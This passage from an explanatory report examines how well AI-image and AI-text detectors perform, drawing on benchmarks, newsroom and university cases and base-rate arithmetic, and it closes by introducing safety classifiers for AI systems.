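*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 126 AI pictures as found online and again after cropping each image to the picture itself. Cropping raised the sensitivity of ten visual detectors by an average of 5 points, probably because it removed irrelevant text and buttons. It lowered the sensitivity of eight general-purpose AI models by 12.8 points, because some of them had relied on watermarks and captions. For example, GPT-5.6 flagged a picture of a train that carried the watermark of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, but did not flag the same picture without the watermark.

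### Generated, edited or enhanced

The broadest target condition for images is any processing by AI, which would include many ordinary phone photographs because phones use machine-learning software to merge exposures, reduce noise and sharpen detail. The narrowest is a picture generated entirely by AI. Photographs partly edited by AI fall between the two, and the edits may change what the picture shows or only tidy it up.

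In November 2026, the American congressman Ro Khanna posted a photograph taken while he was watching football with his father. OpenAI's verification tool detected SynthID, an invisible Google watermark that OpenAI also embeds in its pictures. Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026) reports Khanna's explanation that AI had blurred some family photos in the background. Khanna then posted a version with those photos blocked out instead, and the tool found no watermark in it. The watermark correctly showed that AI had processed the first file, but many readers would have taken it to mean that AI had invented the scene.

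Automatic labels have the same problem. PetaPixel's *Instagram's 'Made With AI' Tag is Inaccurate, Misleading, and Needs to Go* (2024) describes a photographer whose pictures received Instagram's AI label after software had removed noise from them. Screenshots of the same pictures did not get the label.

*Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) shows how much five commercial detectors differ on edited pictures. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, ran the test in April and May 2026. It started with 15 photographs of the Iran war from sources such as Reuters and *The New York Times* and used AI tools to make two edited versions of each. The light edit improved the lighting and blurred the background, while the heavy edit changed the meaning, such as by adding a missile strike. A score of 50% or more counted as a flag.

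| Detector | Real photographs flagged, of 15 | Lightly edited versions flagged | Heavily edited versions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 | 14 | 12 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| AI or Not | 1 | 13 | 15 |
| Hive | 0 | 4 | 9 or 11 |
| Sightengine | 0 | 4 | 5 |

(NewsGuard gives Hive's result on heavy edits both as nine pictures and as 73.33%, which would be eleven.)

ScamAI's 14 flags on lightly edited pictures are correct if any AI editing counts, but false positives if only edits that change a picture's meaning count. Sightengine's founder told NewsGuard that the company's basic model is meant to detect fully generated or heavily edited pictures, yet it missed ten of the 15 heavy edits. An image generator may also redraw the whole picture when asked for a small change, so the rates for light edits may not apply to edits made with a phone's software.

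Because NewsGuard used only 15 photographs, ScamAI's false positive rate could be from about 16% to 68%, and Hive's and Sightengine's could be as high as 18%. NewsGuard also used the free or cheapest version of each product, and took the photographs from publishers instead of collecting reposted copies.

### Establishing where a picture came from

The best reference standard for a photograph is usually the camera original, especially a raw file of sensor readings together with the frames taken just before and after it. But photographers don't always keep these files, and people who film in dangerous places may not want to hand them over. Many phones save only a processed version. A camera original can also be misleading, since someone can photograph a screen showing an AI picture.

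Signed provenance records can make checking easier. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry standards body, has written a specification for them. gen-ai.news' *Apple, Content Authenticity, and the War to Prove What's Real* (2026) explains that a record can list the camera that took a picture, the software that edited it and any AI tools involved. The camera or program adds a cryptographic signature, which no longer matches if someone alters the file or the record.

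A valid signature is strong evidence if the signing system is secure, but most photographs have none. Only some cameras support the standard, and according to PhotoWorkout's *Is This Real?*, Nikon suspended its service in 2025 after a flaw in its signing. A screenshot creates a new file without the signature. Suppose that 2% of real photographs in circulation carry a valid camera signature and no AI pictures do. The likelihood ratio for a missing signature is then 1/0.98, or about 1.02, so its absence is almost no evidence of AI. Evaluators who took their real photographs only from signed files would get an unusual sample, mostly from recent cameras and copied less than most pictures in circulation.

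Watermarks can identify AI pictures but can't show that a photograph is real. In December 2026, pictures that appeared to show President Trump kissing a woman on a golf course spread on social media. ZeroGPT rated them "93% real", but *That's Not Natalie Harp With President Trump. But Is It AI?* (Novak, 2026) reports that a watermark check traced them to OpenAI's tools. The check would have missed pictures from a generator that adds no watermark.

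Watermark detectors can also make mistakes. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that Google's SynthID detector labelled five pictures shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google updated the tool after the investigation. The denials are an imperfect standard, as they were for the admissions essays, partly because someone may not know that an editing app used AI.

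A photo agency credit is easier to obtain than an original, but it doesn't guarantee that a picture is real. In March 2026, the Dutch news agency ANP removed about 1,000 Iran-related pictures because it suspected AI manipulation in some of them. *How fake images from Iran misled media outlets* (Baig and Kietzmann, 2026) describes how the Iranian agency SalamPix supplied AI pictures to the French agency Abaca Press, which passed them on to other agencies. *Der Spiegel*, RTL and Deutsche Welle published SalamPix material. If an evaluator had used the AI pictures as examples of real photographs, a detector's correct flags would have been counted as false positives.

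### Deepfake-Eval-2024

For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected pictures that people had found suspicious. Most came from users of TrueMedia.org, a free checking service for journalists and later the general public. Others came from posts on X that users had flagged as possibly manipulated. The set had 767 real and 1,208 fake images. It resembles a clinical series more than most detector tests do, because somebody had doubted the real pictures too.

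Seven people labelled the pictures using original sources, fact-checks and visible signs of AI. They excluded pictures they couldn't classify and pictures without realistic faces. When they found no conclusive source, they could still label a picture fake if it had at least three kinds of visible AI trait, such as waxy skin or deformed hands. Convincing fakes with no known source were therefore likely to be excluded, which probably made the set easier for detectors. When the team leader rechecked 269 images, 9% of the labels changed, always to or from "unknown".

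Three open detectors that had done very well in their developers' own tests were barely better than guessing.

| Detector | AUC in original tests | AUC on circulating images | Real images flagged | Fake images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFD | 0.94 | 0.56 | 99% | 0.1% |
| DistilDIRE | 0.99 | 0.52 | 83% | 13% |
| NPR | 0.98 | 0.53 | 22% | 71% |

Chandra and colleagues describe the average fall in AUC as 45%, which understates the loss. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the detectors' average fell from 0.97 to 0.54, so they lost more than nine tenths of their advantage over guessing.

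The best commercial detectors, in their December 2024 versions, did much better. The top three caught 79%, 71% and 64% of the fake images and, judging by their published positive predictive values, wrongly flagged roughly 4%, 1% and 2% of the real ones. Contracts prevented Chandra and colleagues from naming the products, so a newsroom can't use these figures to choose one. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) tested commercial tools on political deepfakes. Four had an AUC above 90% on images, but only two had an accuracy above 90%, a difference that poorly placed thresholds could explain.

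### WildAIGC-Bench

In October 2026, Yu and colleagues published a newer collection of 600 AI-generated or edited pictures and 638 photographs. They found the AI pictures by following news events and fact-checks. Human reviewers accepted a picture only with specific evidence, such as the creator's admission, an original photograph or a published investigation. They used no detector to select the pictures, so the set avoids incorporation bias. But it can include only AI pictures whose origin somebody has documented, so it misses those that fooled everyone.

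The photographs cover subjects similar to those in the AI pictures and have photographers' credits or archive records. They come from 89 web pages, compared with 487 for the AI pictures. They are probably cleaner than the average reposted photograph, so the false positive rates may underestimate how often detectors wrongly flag photographs that have passed through several platforms.

Yu and colleagues tested 24 systems. The table gives results for seven of them, on cropped pictures where a crop was available. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing gives 50%.

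| System | AI pictures caught | Photographs flagged | Balanced accuracy | Average on eight other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE-518, visual detector | 22.8% | 1.7% | 61% | 95% |
| B-Free, visual detector | 36.3% | 3.1% | 67% | 87% |
| CO-SPY, visual detector | 33.5% | 26.5% | 54% | 71% |
| UniGenDet, specialist language-and-image model | 45.0% | 9.6% | 68% | 77% |
| FakeVLM, specialist language-and-image model | 66.5% | 49.5% | 58% | 72% |
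| GPT-5.6 Sol, general-purpose model | 40.5% | 1.7% | 69% | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, general-purpose model | 60.0% | 1.6% | 79% | Not tested |

PE-518 performed almost perfectly on several earlier benchmarks but missed more than three quarters of these AI pictures. Visual detectors did worse here mostly because they missed more AI pictures. Their sensitivity was 21 to 70 points below their averages elsewhere, while specificity improved for five of the ten. Their AUCs also fell by 7 to 45 points, so changing their thresholds could not have restored their earlier performance.

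Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest balanced accuracy, but it missed two fifths of the AI pictures. It wrongly flagged only 10 of the 638 photographs. If the photographs are independent, its real false positive rate could be from about 0.8% to 2.9%. General-purpose models can also use information about past events, an advantage that may disappear in breaking news. Moonshot's Kimi K3 correctly flagged a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the sign had survived the real wildfire. GPT-5.6 accepted the same picture as real because the lighting and terrain looked right. Some models' training data may also have included the pictures or articles debunking them.

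Small edits were the hardest to detect. Yu and colleagues had 20 edited pictures with their original photographs, and in 17 of these pairs most systems accepted both versions. In one pair, someone had removed two parked vehicles from a photograph and submitted the edited version as proof that a fire hazard was gone. For that pair, none of the 24 systems both accepted the original and flagged the edit.

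### Why earlier benchmarks looked easier

Some of the high scores on earlier benchmarks may come from accidental differences between the real and AI pictures. Pandey found that every real picture in Chameleon, a collection of images from the web, is exactly 500 pixels wide, while only one of its 11,170 generated pictures is. A program that measured only the width would make almost no errors. In GenImage, another benchmark, the photographs are JPEG files and the generated pictures are PNG files, so a detector can do well by recognizing compression.

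How an evaluator corrects for image size can change which detector catches more AI pictures. Camera photographs are much larger than most generated pictures, so the evaluator has to shrink the photographs or crop them to match. A detector trained on photographs and their autoencoder copies caught 4.4 percentage points more AI pictures than one trained on 162,000 generated images when Pandey shrank the photographs, but 9.7 points fewer when Pandey cropped them.

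A detector's false positive rate also depends on the photographs used to train it. *SSAFE* (2026) trained one detector design on four different collections and tested it on recent smartphone and web photographs. The false positive rate was 70.3% with one collection of 50,000 images, 34.4% with the largest collection, of 288,000, and 1.7% with the developers' own selection of 10,000. A detector trained on unsuitable photographs can therefore wrongly flag many modern phone pictures even before anyone reposts them.

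### The photographs from Niloofar Square

On 1 March 2026, the photojournalist Erfan Kouchari photographed victims of a strike on Niloofar Square in eastern Tehran for a state-affiliated Iranian news outlet. Publications including *The Telegraph* and *The Guardian* used the pictures. A user on X who claimed to be a visual effects artist then called them "very likely all AI-generated images". The user posted verdicts from Gemini and ChatGPT as evidence, along with coloured heatmaps that looked like the output of a forensic detector. Other users shared the heatmaps as proof.

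Two specialists whom anlen and Alimardani consulted doubted that the heatmaps came from a real detector. Nikos Sarris, a researcher in media verification, noted that AI-image detectors typically assess a picture as a whole rather than marking separate patches. İlke Demir, who runs a company that traces the origins of media, believed that AI had generated the heatmaps themselves. These objections took away much of the evidence against the photographs, but they could not show that the scene was real.

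Better evidence came from outside the disputed files. Kouchari posted the originals beside the published versions. Both showed the same young man, elderly man and girl in pyjamas in identical positions. The original was flat and naturally lit, while the published version was heavily processed. Some editing filters use AI enhancement, which could confuse a detector without changing what a picture shows. A second photographer, Hamid Vakili, recorded the scene seconds later from another position, with different victims in view.

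The second set of photographs is probably the strongest evidence, because a forger would have had to invent a consistent scene from two angles. It is not fully independent, since both photographers worked for the same wire service, Parspix/ABACA. The agency credit alone would have been weak evidence, because Abaca Press also distributed the SalamPix fakes. Kouchari's originals would be more convincing if an outside expert had examined the raw files, because the versions on Instagram were copies. Kouchari later deleted the post.

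A real detector caused a similar dispute over a video during the same war. Hive rated footage of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in a café as 96.9% likely to be AI-generated, and some users cited this as proof that he was dead. Other pictures and videos of the café confirmed that the footage was authentic. Blachez and colleagues suggest that a filter or light edit had blurred the background and misled the detector.

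## What a positive result means in a classroom and in a newsroom

A university and a newspaper can run the same detector at the same setting and rightly draw different conclusions from a flag, because AI use is more common in some kinds of writing than in others. The detector's errors also have different consequences for each.

### The same flag at different base rates

In the thousand-essay class, where AI wrote 10% of the essays, a flag was right about 91% of the time. This figure is the positive predictive value. The table gives it for other shares of AI writing and other false positive rates, assuming in every case that the detector catches 90% of AI texts.

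| Share of texts written by AI | False positive rate 0.1% | False positive rate 1% | False positive rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 48% | 15% |
| 5% | 98% | 83% | 49% |
| 10% | 99% | 91% | 67% |
| 30% | 99.7% | 97% | 89% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

Each entry comes from a formula that *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives for medical tests. With P as the prevalence, it reads:

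positive predictive value = sensitivity × P / [sensitivity × P + false positive rate × (1 − P)]

Half of the flags are wrong when the odds of AI use, P/(1 − P), equal the false positive rate divided by the sensitivity. If AI use is any rarer, most flags fall on human writing. This threshold is a prevalence of about 1.1% for a detector with a 1% false positive rate and about 5.3% for one with a 5% rate.

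Schnell works through an example with a slightly different detector, which catches 95% of AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If AI wrote 100 of 10,000 essays, the detector would flag 95 AI essays and 495 human ones, so only 16% of its flags would be correct. If AI wrote half the essays, 95% of its flags would be correct.

When AI use is rare, lowering the false positive rate improves a detector's predictive value far more than raising its sensitivity. In the table's first row, a detector with a 1% false positive rate has a predictive value of 48%. Catching every AI text instead of 90% of them would raise that to only 50%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 90%.

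### Counting false flags at a university

Vanderbilt University in Tennessee switched off Turnitin's detector in August 2023. Its *Guidance on AI detection and why we're disabling Turnitin's AI detector* (2023) notes that the university submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022. At the 1% false positive rate that Turnitin claimed, the detector could have wrongly flagged around 750 of them.

The calculation applies the 1% false positive rate to all 75,000 papers, so it assumes that students wrote every one. That was reasonable for 2022, because ChatGPT appeared only on 30 November. In later years some of the papers would be AI-written, and those can't be false positives. The table shows the expected results for 75,000 papers at other levels of AI use, assuming a sensitivity of 90%.

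| Share written by AI | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 750 | 100% |
| 1% | 675 | 743 | 52% |
| 10% | 6,750 | 675 | 9% |
| 30% | 20,250 | 525 | 2.5% |

The number of wrong flags changes fairly little, so an administrator planning for appeals can use 750 as an estimate of how many papers by honest students could come under suspicion in a year. But the share of flags that are wrong falls from 100% to 2.5%. A panel weighing one student's case needs that share, which can't be worked out from the 750 alone.

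Washington State University repeated the calculation when it cancelled its contract for Turnitin's detector in February 2026. In *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* (Davis, 2026), a memo to instructors, the vice provost reports that the university ran 148,547 assessments through Turnitin in autumn 2024, and that a 1% false positive rate would mean about 1,485 wrong flags. This estimate assumes that students wrote everything. That assumption was much weaker by 2024, since Isley and colleagues found AI writing in the essays of nearly half of that year's applicants to the program they studied. If AI wrote 30% of the assessments, the expected number of wrong flags would be about 1,040.

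Because Turnitin really did check these assessments, the university could also have counted the flags. Davis doesn't give that number, but it would set a limit on how many flags were wrong, even without knowing the detector's sensitivity:

share of flags that are wrong ≤ false positive rate / share of texts flagged

If Turnitin flagged 10% of the assessments and its false positive rate was 1%, at most one flag in ten was wrong. If it flagged only 2%, up to half of the flags could have been wrong.

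Davis also reports that a third of the university's hearings on AI use between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the detector's result was the only evidence. This shows that instructors often brought a case with nothing except a flag. It doesn't show how often the detector was wrong, because the boards decided only that the evidence was insufficient, which they would do whether or not the student had used AI.

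The university doesn't allow a misconduct case to rest on a detector's result alone, and that rule makes sense even when nearly all flags are right. At 30% AI use, a flag would be correct about 97% of the time, but acting on flags alone would still penalize about a thousand pieces of honest work in one term. The case for dropping the detector altogether depends more on how instructors use it and on other objections. Davis mentions risks to students' privacy, tools that disguise AI text, and the fact that students can't see Turnitin's report before their instructor does.

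Other universities have made similar decisions. The University of the Free State in South Africa stopped using AI detectors on 1 July 2026 (du Toit, 2026). Nanyang Technological University in Singapore will stop in 2027 and will not rely on AI probability scores as evidence of misconduct (CNA, *NTU to stop using 'fundamentally unreliable' AI detector from 2027*, 2026).

### From a class average to one student

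A teacher who has watched a student draft the essay might put the chance of AI use at 1% instead of the 10% for the whole class. A flag from the detector then raises it to 48%, as in the first row of the predictive-value table.

Evidence gathered after the flag also has a likelihood ratio and enters the calculation in the same way. For example, suppose that 60% of honest students can show a version history with a week of gradual writing, compared with 5% of students who submitted an AI-written essay, since they could retype a chatbot's answer slowly. The likelihood ratio for this version history is 0.05/0.60, or 1/12. Suppose also that 90% of honest students can explain their argument well in an interview, compared with 45% of those who submitted AI-written essays. The likelihood ratio for a good explanation is then 0.45/0.90, or 1/2.

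| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds that AI wrote the essay | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class average | | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| The detector flags the essay | 90 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| The version history shows gradual writing | 1/12 | 0.83 to 1 | 45% |
| The student explains the argument well | 1/2 | 0.42 to 1 | 29% |

These ratios are invented, and a real panel would have to estimate its own. Even rough values are useful because they show that good drafts can offset most of the effect of a flag.

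Missing drafts are much weaker evidence. In the example, 40% of honest students have no draft history, perhaps because they wrote the essay in one sitting or pasted it from another program. Of the students who submitted AI-written essays, 95% have none. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, which would raise the probability after a flag from 91% to 96%. A panel that treats missing drafts as proof therefore gives them far too much weight.

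A denial is also weak evidence. If 40% of students who used AI would admit it when asked, and 1% of honest students would confess under pressure, a denial lowers the probability that the student used AI only from 91% to 86%. An admission is much stronger evidence. Vanderbilt advises instructors to talk to students and expects that some will admit AI use "if approached correctly".

### Evidence that repeats the flag

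Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent once the truth is known. Among honest students, for example, those the detector wrongly flags must be no more likely than the rest to do badly in the interview. But an honest student who finds the subject difficult might write in stock phrases that set off the detector, and also struggle to explain the essay.

A teacher's feeling that an essay sounds like a chatbot overlaps with the flag even more, because the same wording may have caused both. If that feeling was the reason for running the detector, it has already raised the starting probability above the class average, so the panel shouldn't count it again as support for the flag.

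A second detector has the same weakness. If its errors were independent of the first one's, another flag would raise the odds from 10 to 1 to 900 to 1. But if it also flags half of the honest essays that the first detector flagged, its likelihood ratio for essays flagged by the first is only 0.90/0.50, or 1.8. The odds then rise to 18 to 1, a 95% probability that the essay is AI-written.

How much two detectors' errors overlap depends on how the detectors work. Visokay and colleagues compared the open Pangram model, a trained classifier, with the zero-shot detector Binoculars on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022. Both detectors flagged 5,278 of the pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. Pangram 4 shares more errors with the open model, which comes from the same company. In one benchmark, Pangram 4 missed 36% of the AI texts that the open model missed,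 but only 4% of those the open model caught.

Comparing the essay with the student's earlier work, as Vanderbilt recommends, can provide better evidence. The most useful earlier essays are ones the student wrote under supervision, and the teacher can run those through the detector too. If the detector flags half of them, it is probably reacting to the student's style. A flag on this student's work then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.8 instead of 90, and the probability that AI wrote the disputed essay falls from 91% to 17%. A teacher needs several supervised essays for this, since one or two provide little evidence about the student's false positive rate.

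Vanderbilt also suggests looking for factual errors and invented sources, which language models sometimes produce. An invented source is evidence fairly independent of the flag, because a text detector doesn't look up references. But students sometimes copy references wrongly, so the teacher should check whether a similar article exists.

### Staff copy, submissions and breaking-news pictures

A newsroom or publisher may check work by its own staff, unsolicited submissions and pictures of unknown origin. These differ greatly in how often AI is used and how much harm a mistake does. For staff work and submissions, the table uses the same text detector as before, with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate. For pictures, it uses the rates Yu and colleagues measured for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which caught 60% of AI pictures and wrongly flagged 1.6% of photographs.

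| | Assumed AI share | Chance that a flagged item is AI-made | Chance that an unflagged item is AI-made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff articles | 1% | 48% | 0.1% |
| Unsolicited stories | 50% | 99% | 9% |
| Doubtful news pictures | 60% | 98% | 38% |

A flag on a staff article is about as likely to be wrong as right, and an accusation could end a reporter's career. The flag is therefore a reason for an editor to ask for notes, recordings and drafts, and to call the people quoted in the story, before drawing any conclusion.

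*Clarkesworld*, an American science-fiction magazine, received about 1,100 unsolicited submissions a month in 2021. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) reports that the number had doubled by February 2023, forcing the magazine to close submissions temporarily. If people still wrote 1,100 of those stories and AI wrote the rest, 99% of the detector's flags would be right, but it would still wrongly flag 11 writers a month, or 1% of the human writers.

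The harm from those 11 flags depends on what the editor does next. Neil Clarke, who runs the magazine, told NPR, "Submissions should end in rejection, not an accusation". Clarke doesn't screen manuscripts with a detector, but thinks some of these tools could help overwhelmed editors who check the results. If an editor rejects a story without mentioning the flag, an honest writer loses one sale but keeps their reputation. The writer also never learns of the flag, so they can't challenge it.

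Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years of experience, learned from a prospective client that several detectors had flagged her writing sample, which she says she wrote without AI. The client hired someone else and told NPR that the reasons were experience and fit. McGraw now avoids em dashes and leaves out some commas, hoping her writing will look human. Nobody else can confirm how she wrote the sample, so her case shows how a flag can affect a writer but not how often flags are wrong.

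Published writing carries an extra risk of a false positive. The computer scientist Chris Callison-Burch told NPR that text from a language model's training data is unusually predictable to the model, so a detector that measures predictability may flag it. In late 2022, a detector reported 98.7% confidence that a machine had written a passage from Janelle Shane's 2019 book about AI. Unpublished manuscripts don't carry this risk, so testing a detector on a famous author's old books may understate its accuracy on new submissions.

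Published comparisons of detectors can also include a far higher share of AI text than an editor will see. A June 2026 study of four detectors, cited by NPR, used 160 academic papers, three quarters of which involved AI. If a detector had 90% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate, 98% of its flags would be correct on such a collection, but only 49% would be correct if 5% of submissions were AI-written.

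A false positive does the most harm when a publication names the writer. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review, days after awarding the prize, because a journalist had reported that a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and Visokay and colleagues note that there was no conclusive finding when they wrote. If 5% of shortlisted stories were AI-written, a flagged story would have an 83% chance of being AI-written if the detector's false positive rate were 1%, and a 99.8% chance if it were 0.01%. Readers need to know which detector the journalist used and how it performs on literary fiction. They also need to know how many other stories the journalist checked, because testing many prize-winners makes at least one false flag more likely.

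With breaking-news pictures, an unflagged result is the greater danger. The 60% in the table is close to the share of fakes in Chandra and colleagues' collection of suspicious pictures. At that share, a picture the detector doesn't flag still has a 38% chance of being AI-made. An editor with minutes to decide may be tempted to treat the result as permission to publish. Waiting is also risky, since doubts about a real photograph can spread quickly, as they did with the photographs from Niloofar Square.

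### An audit of American newspapers

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of how common AI writing is in newspapers. The researchers, some of whom work at Pangram Labs, ran Pangram 2.0 on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. The detector labelled 5.2% of the articles "AI-generated" and 3.9% "mixed", for a total of about 9%.

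The figure was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. Among articles from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* that summer, Pangram detected AI use in 4.56% of opinion pieces and 0.71% of other articles. Most opinion writers with a flagged piece were occasional contributors, while veteran columnists had rates below 0.5%.

To check for false positives, Russell and colleagues ran Pangram on 5,029 opinion pieces that the same three newspapers published before December 2022. It flagged five, or 0.10% (95% confidence interval 0.04% to 0.23%). If this rate applied to every kind of article, the share of flags that were wrong would differ greatly from one kind to another.

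| | Flags per 10,000 articles | Wrong flags per 10,000 | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All articles in the audit | 915 | About 10, up to 23 | 1–3% |
| Opinion pieces in the three papers | 456 | About 10, up to 23 | 2–5% |
| Other articles in the three papers | 71 | About 10, up to 23 | 14–32% |

A flag on a news report in one of these papers therefore deserves much more doubt than a flag on an opinion piece, even though the detector and its error rate are the same.

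Old opinion pieces from national papers are a weak control because they may not represent local news. Weather reports had the highest average AI score of any subject, and they often follow a template, which a detector might mistake for AI writing. Old weather reports from the same local papers would have been a better control. A separate collection of articles by individual reporters is somewhat reassuring, though, because detected AI use in it rose from about 0% before 2023 to more than 40% on average in 2025.

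The detector Russell and colleagues used also flagged AI use in 31% of the articles in other languages, compared with 8% of those in English. To test whether machine translation could explain the gap, they translated 300 English articles into 12 languages with GPT-4.1 and ran the detector again. The scores fell by 13% on average, so translation was more likely to hide AI use than to create a false flag. They tried only one translation model, and translated American news may differ from articles that reporters wrote in Spanish.

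A flag also doesn't show who used AI or for what. One article contained an apparently AI-generated quotation that a source had probably sent to the reporter. For this reason, Russell and colleagues decline to draw conclusions about individual journalists. They recommend that newspapers ask outside contributors to declare any AI use and that reporters keep a log of their own. These records would give an editor something to check besides the detector's score.

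### From the share flagged to the true share

The share of texts that a detector flags is rarely the share that AI wrote, because some flags are wrong and some AI texts escape. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Let F be the share flagged and P the true share. The flags consist of AI texts that the detector catches and human texts that it wrongly flags:

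F = sensitivity × P + false positive rate × (1 − P)

Collecting the terms that contain P gives

F = false positive rate + P × (sensitivity − false positive rate)

and solving for P gives

P = (F − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it in the equivalent form (F + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

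Suppose a detector with 90% sensitivity flags 10% of a university's essays.

| Specificity | Estimated true share | Correct flags per 1,000 essays | Wrong flags per 1,000 essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10.1% | 91 | 9 |
| 95% | 5.9% | 53 | 47 |

With 99% specificity, the 9 wrong flags nearly balance the 10 AI essays that the detector misses, so the share flagged almost equals the true share. With 95% specificity, nearly half the flags are wrong and the true share is little more than half the share flagged. The university would see the same number of flags in both cases, so it has to measure the false positive rate on its own old essays before it can say how common AI use is or how likely a flagged essay is to be AI-written.

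The formula fails if a detector flags human and AI texts at the same rate, because the denominator is zero and the flags carry no information. It can also give a negative estimate. If a detector with 90% sensitivity and a supposed false positive rate of 5% flags only 3% of essays, the estimate is −2.4%. Chance can cause this in a small sample, but in a large one the real false positive rate must be lower than the university believed.

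When the sensitivity can't be measured, as Isley and colleagues found with their admissions essays, the formula can still give a minimum for the true share of AI-written texts. Setting the sensitivity to 100% gives that minimum, as long as the false positive rate is right.

Uncertainty about a detector's error rates often affects the estimated share of AI-written essays more than the number of essays does. With 100,000 essays, sampling error in a flagged share of 10% is only about 0.2 percentage points either way, but assuming 99% specificity instead of 95% changes the estimate by more than 4 points. Many published intervals ignore uncertainty about error rates. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* compared four standard intervals, three of which treat sensitivity and specificity as known. Rogan and Gladen's interval allows for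 uncertainty in both but performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation.

If the detector in the newspaper audit had a false positive rate of 0.10% and a sensitivity of 90%, the true share would be 10.1%, slightly above the 9.1% flagged. If the false positive rate on local news were as high as 4.5%, the true share would be 5.4%. The estimate would then fall by almost half, but it would still support the finding that AI use is fairly common in American newspapers.

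### Estimating AI text on the web

In an analysis published in October 2026, Visokay and colleagues applied a more elaborate version of this correction to 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of repeated web scans. The pages span January 2019 to August 2026. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text that AI had generated or edited, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

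The estimate covers only pages that a crawler can reach and that have at least 500 characters of text, so it leaves out most social media posts. It counts pages rather than words, and a page that a person wrote and AI edited counts the same as one that AI wrote entirely.

Prevalence ranged from 5.8% on .gov pages and 6.1% on .edu pages to 29.5% on .com pages. Someone checking a single page could use these figures as starting probabilities. A flag from the familiar detector would be right about 85% of the time on a .gov page and 97% on a .com page.

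The correction was essential because the open Pangram model wrongly flagged so many pages from before 2022. Visokay and colleagues estimated its false positive rate on those pages by language, length and kind of site. The table combines two of these rates with the model's 72.5% sensitivity on unfamiliar English benchmarks, as a rough illustration.

| | Estimated AI share, August 2026 | False positive rate before 2022 | Chance that a flag is right |
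|---|---|---|---|
| English-only pages | 32.8% | 4.5% | 89% |
| Pages in English and another language | 20.2% | 28.5% | 39% |

On a bilingual page, a flag from this detector would more often be wrong than right. Researchers can still use the detector to estimate prevalence, because they can subtract the expected number of false positives without knowing which flags are false. That correction doesn't help an editor judging one page, who needs to know whether that page's flag is false.

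Treating every flag on an old page as an error assumes that those pages contained almost no AI text. Visokay and colleagues used Pangram 4's results on 20,100 of the pages to test this assumption. The open model had flagged 1,593 of them, or about 8%. Pangram 4 flagged only two, neither of which the open model had flagged. In the benchmark mentioned earlier, Pangram 4 caught 96% of the AI texts that the open model caught, so if the 1,593 pages had been AI-written, it should have flagged roughly 1,500 of them. Nearly all were therefore almost certainly false positives, though a few could contain text from early language models that Pangram 4 doesn't recognize.

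Sensitivity is harder to establish, since nobody has labelled a large sample of recent web pages as human or AI. The researchers used benchmarks instead, and their only one for languages other than English contained text from 2023 models. The open model detected 36.3% of the AI texts in that benchmark. More than half of the non-English pages were in languages absent from the validation data. If the detector catches half of the AI text on today's non-English pages, the estimate for those pages would fall from 17% to about 13%, and the overall figure would fall by about 1.6 points, to around 22%. That is outside the published interval, which is narrow because the calculation allows for only limited error in the benchmark figures.

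The 24% figure depends mainly on the open Pangram model, because Binoculars adds little information. Binoculars did well on one benchmark, catching 72.7% of fully AI-generated English text. But on the web pages themselves, its sensitivity minus its false positive rate is close to zero according to the fitted model, so a Binoculars flag is almost uninformative there. Its errors on human pages were independent of the open Pangram model's, but this helps little when Binoculars can barely distinguish human pages from AI-generated ones.

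Running Pangram 4 on a random sample of pages from August 2026 would be a more direct check. Visokay and colleagues used that detector only on old pages and benchmarks, partly because Pangram charges by the word. With 20,000 independent pages, the sampling error would be about 0.6 percentage points either way, and so few flags would be wrong that correcting for false positives would barely change the estimate. The estimate would still depend on the share of AI text that Pangram 4 misses, which was 29% in the non-English benchmark.

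## The same tests applied to safety classifiers

A safety classifier is a model that flags or blocks harmful requests to an AI system or harmful answers from it. Like a text detector, it scores each item and flags those above a threshold. But it screens far more items than a teacher does, nearly all of them harmless, and it usually acts before anyone has reviewed them.

### What the classifier judges

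The classifier can check a user's question to a chatbot first, then the answer as the model writes it. If the score exceeds the threshold, the system may refuse, stop the answer partway, send the question to another model or alert a reviewer.

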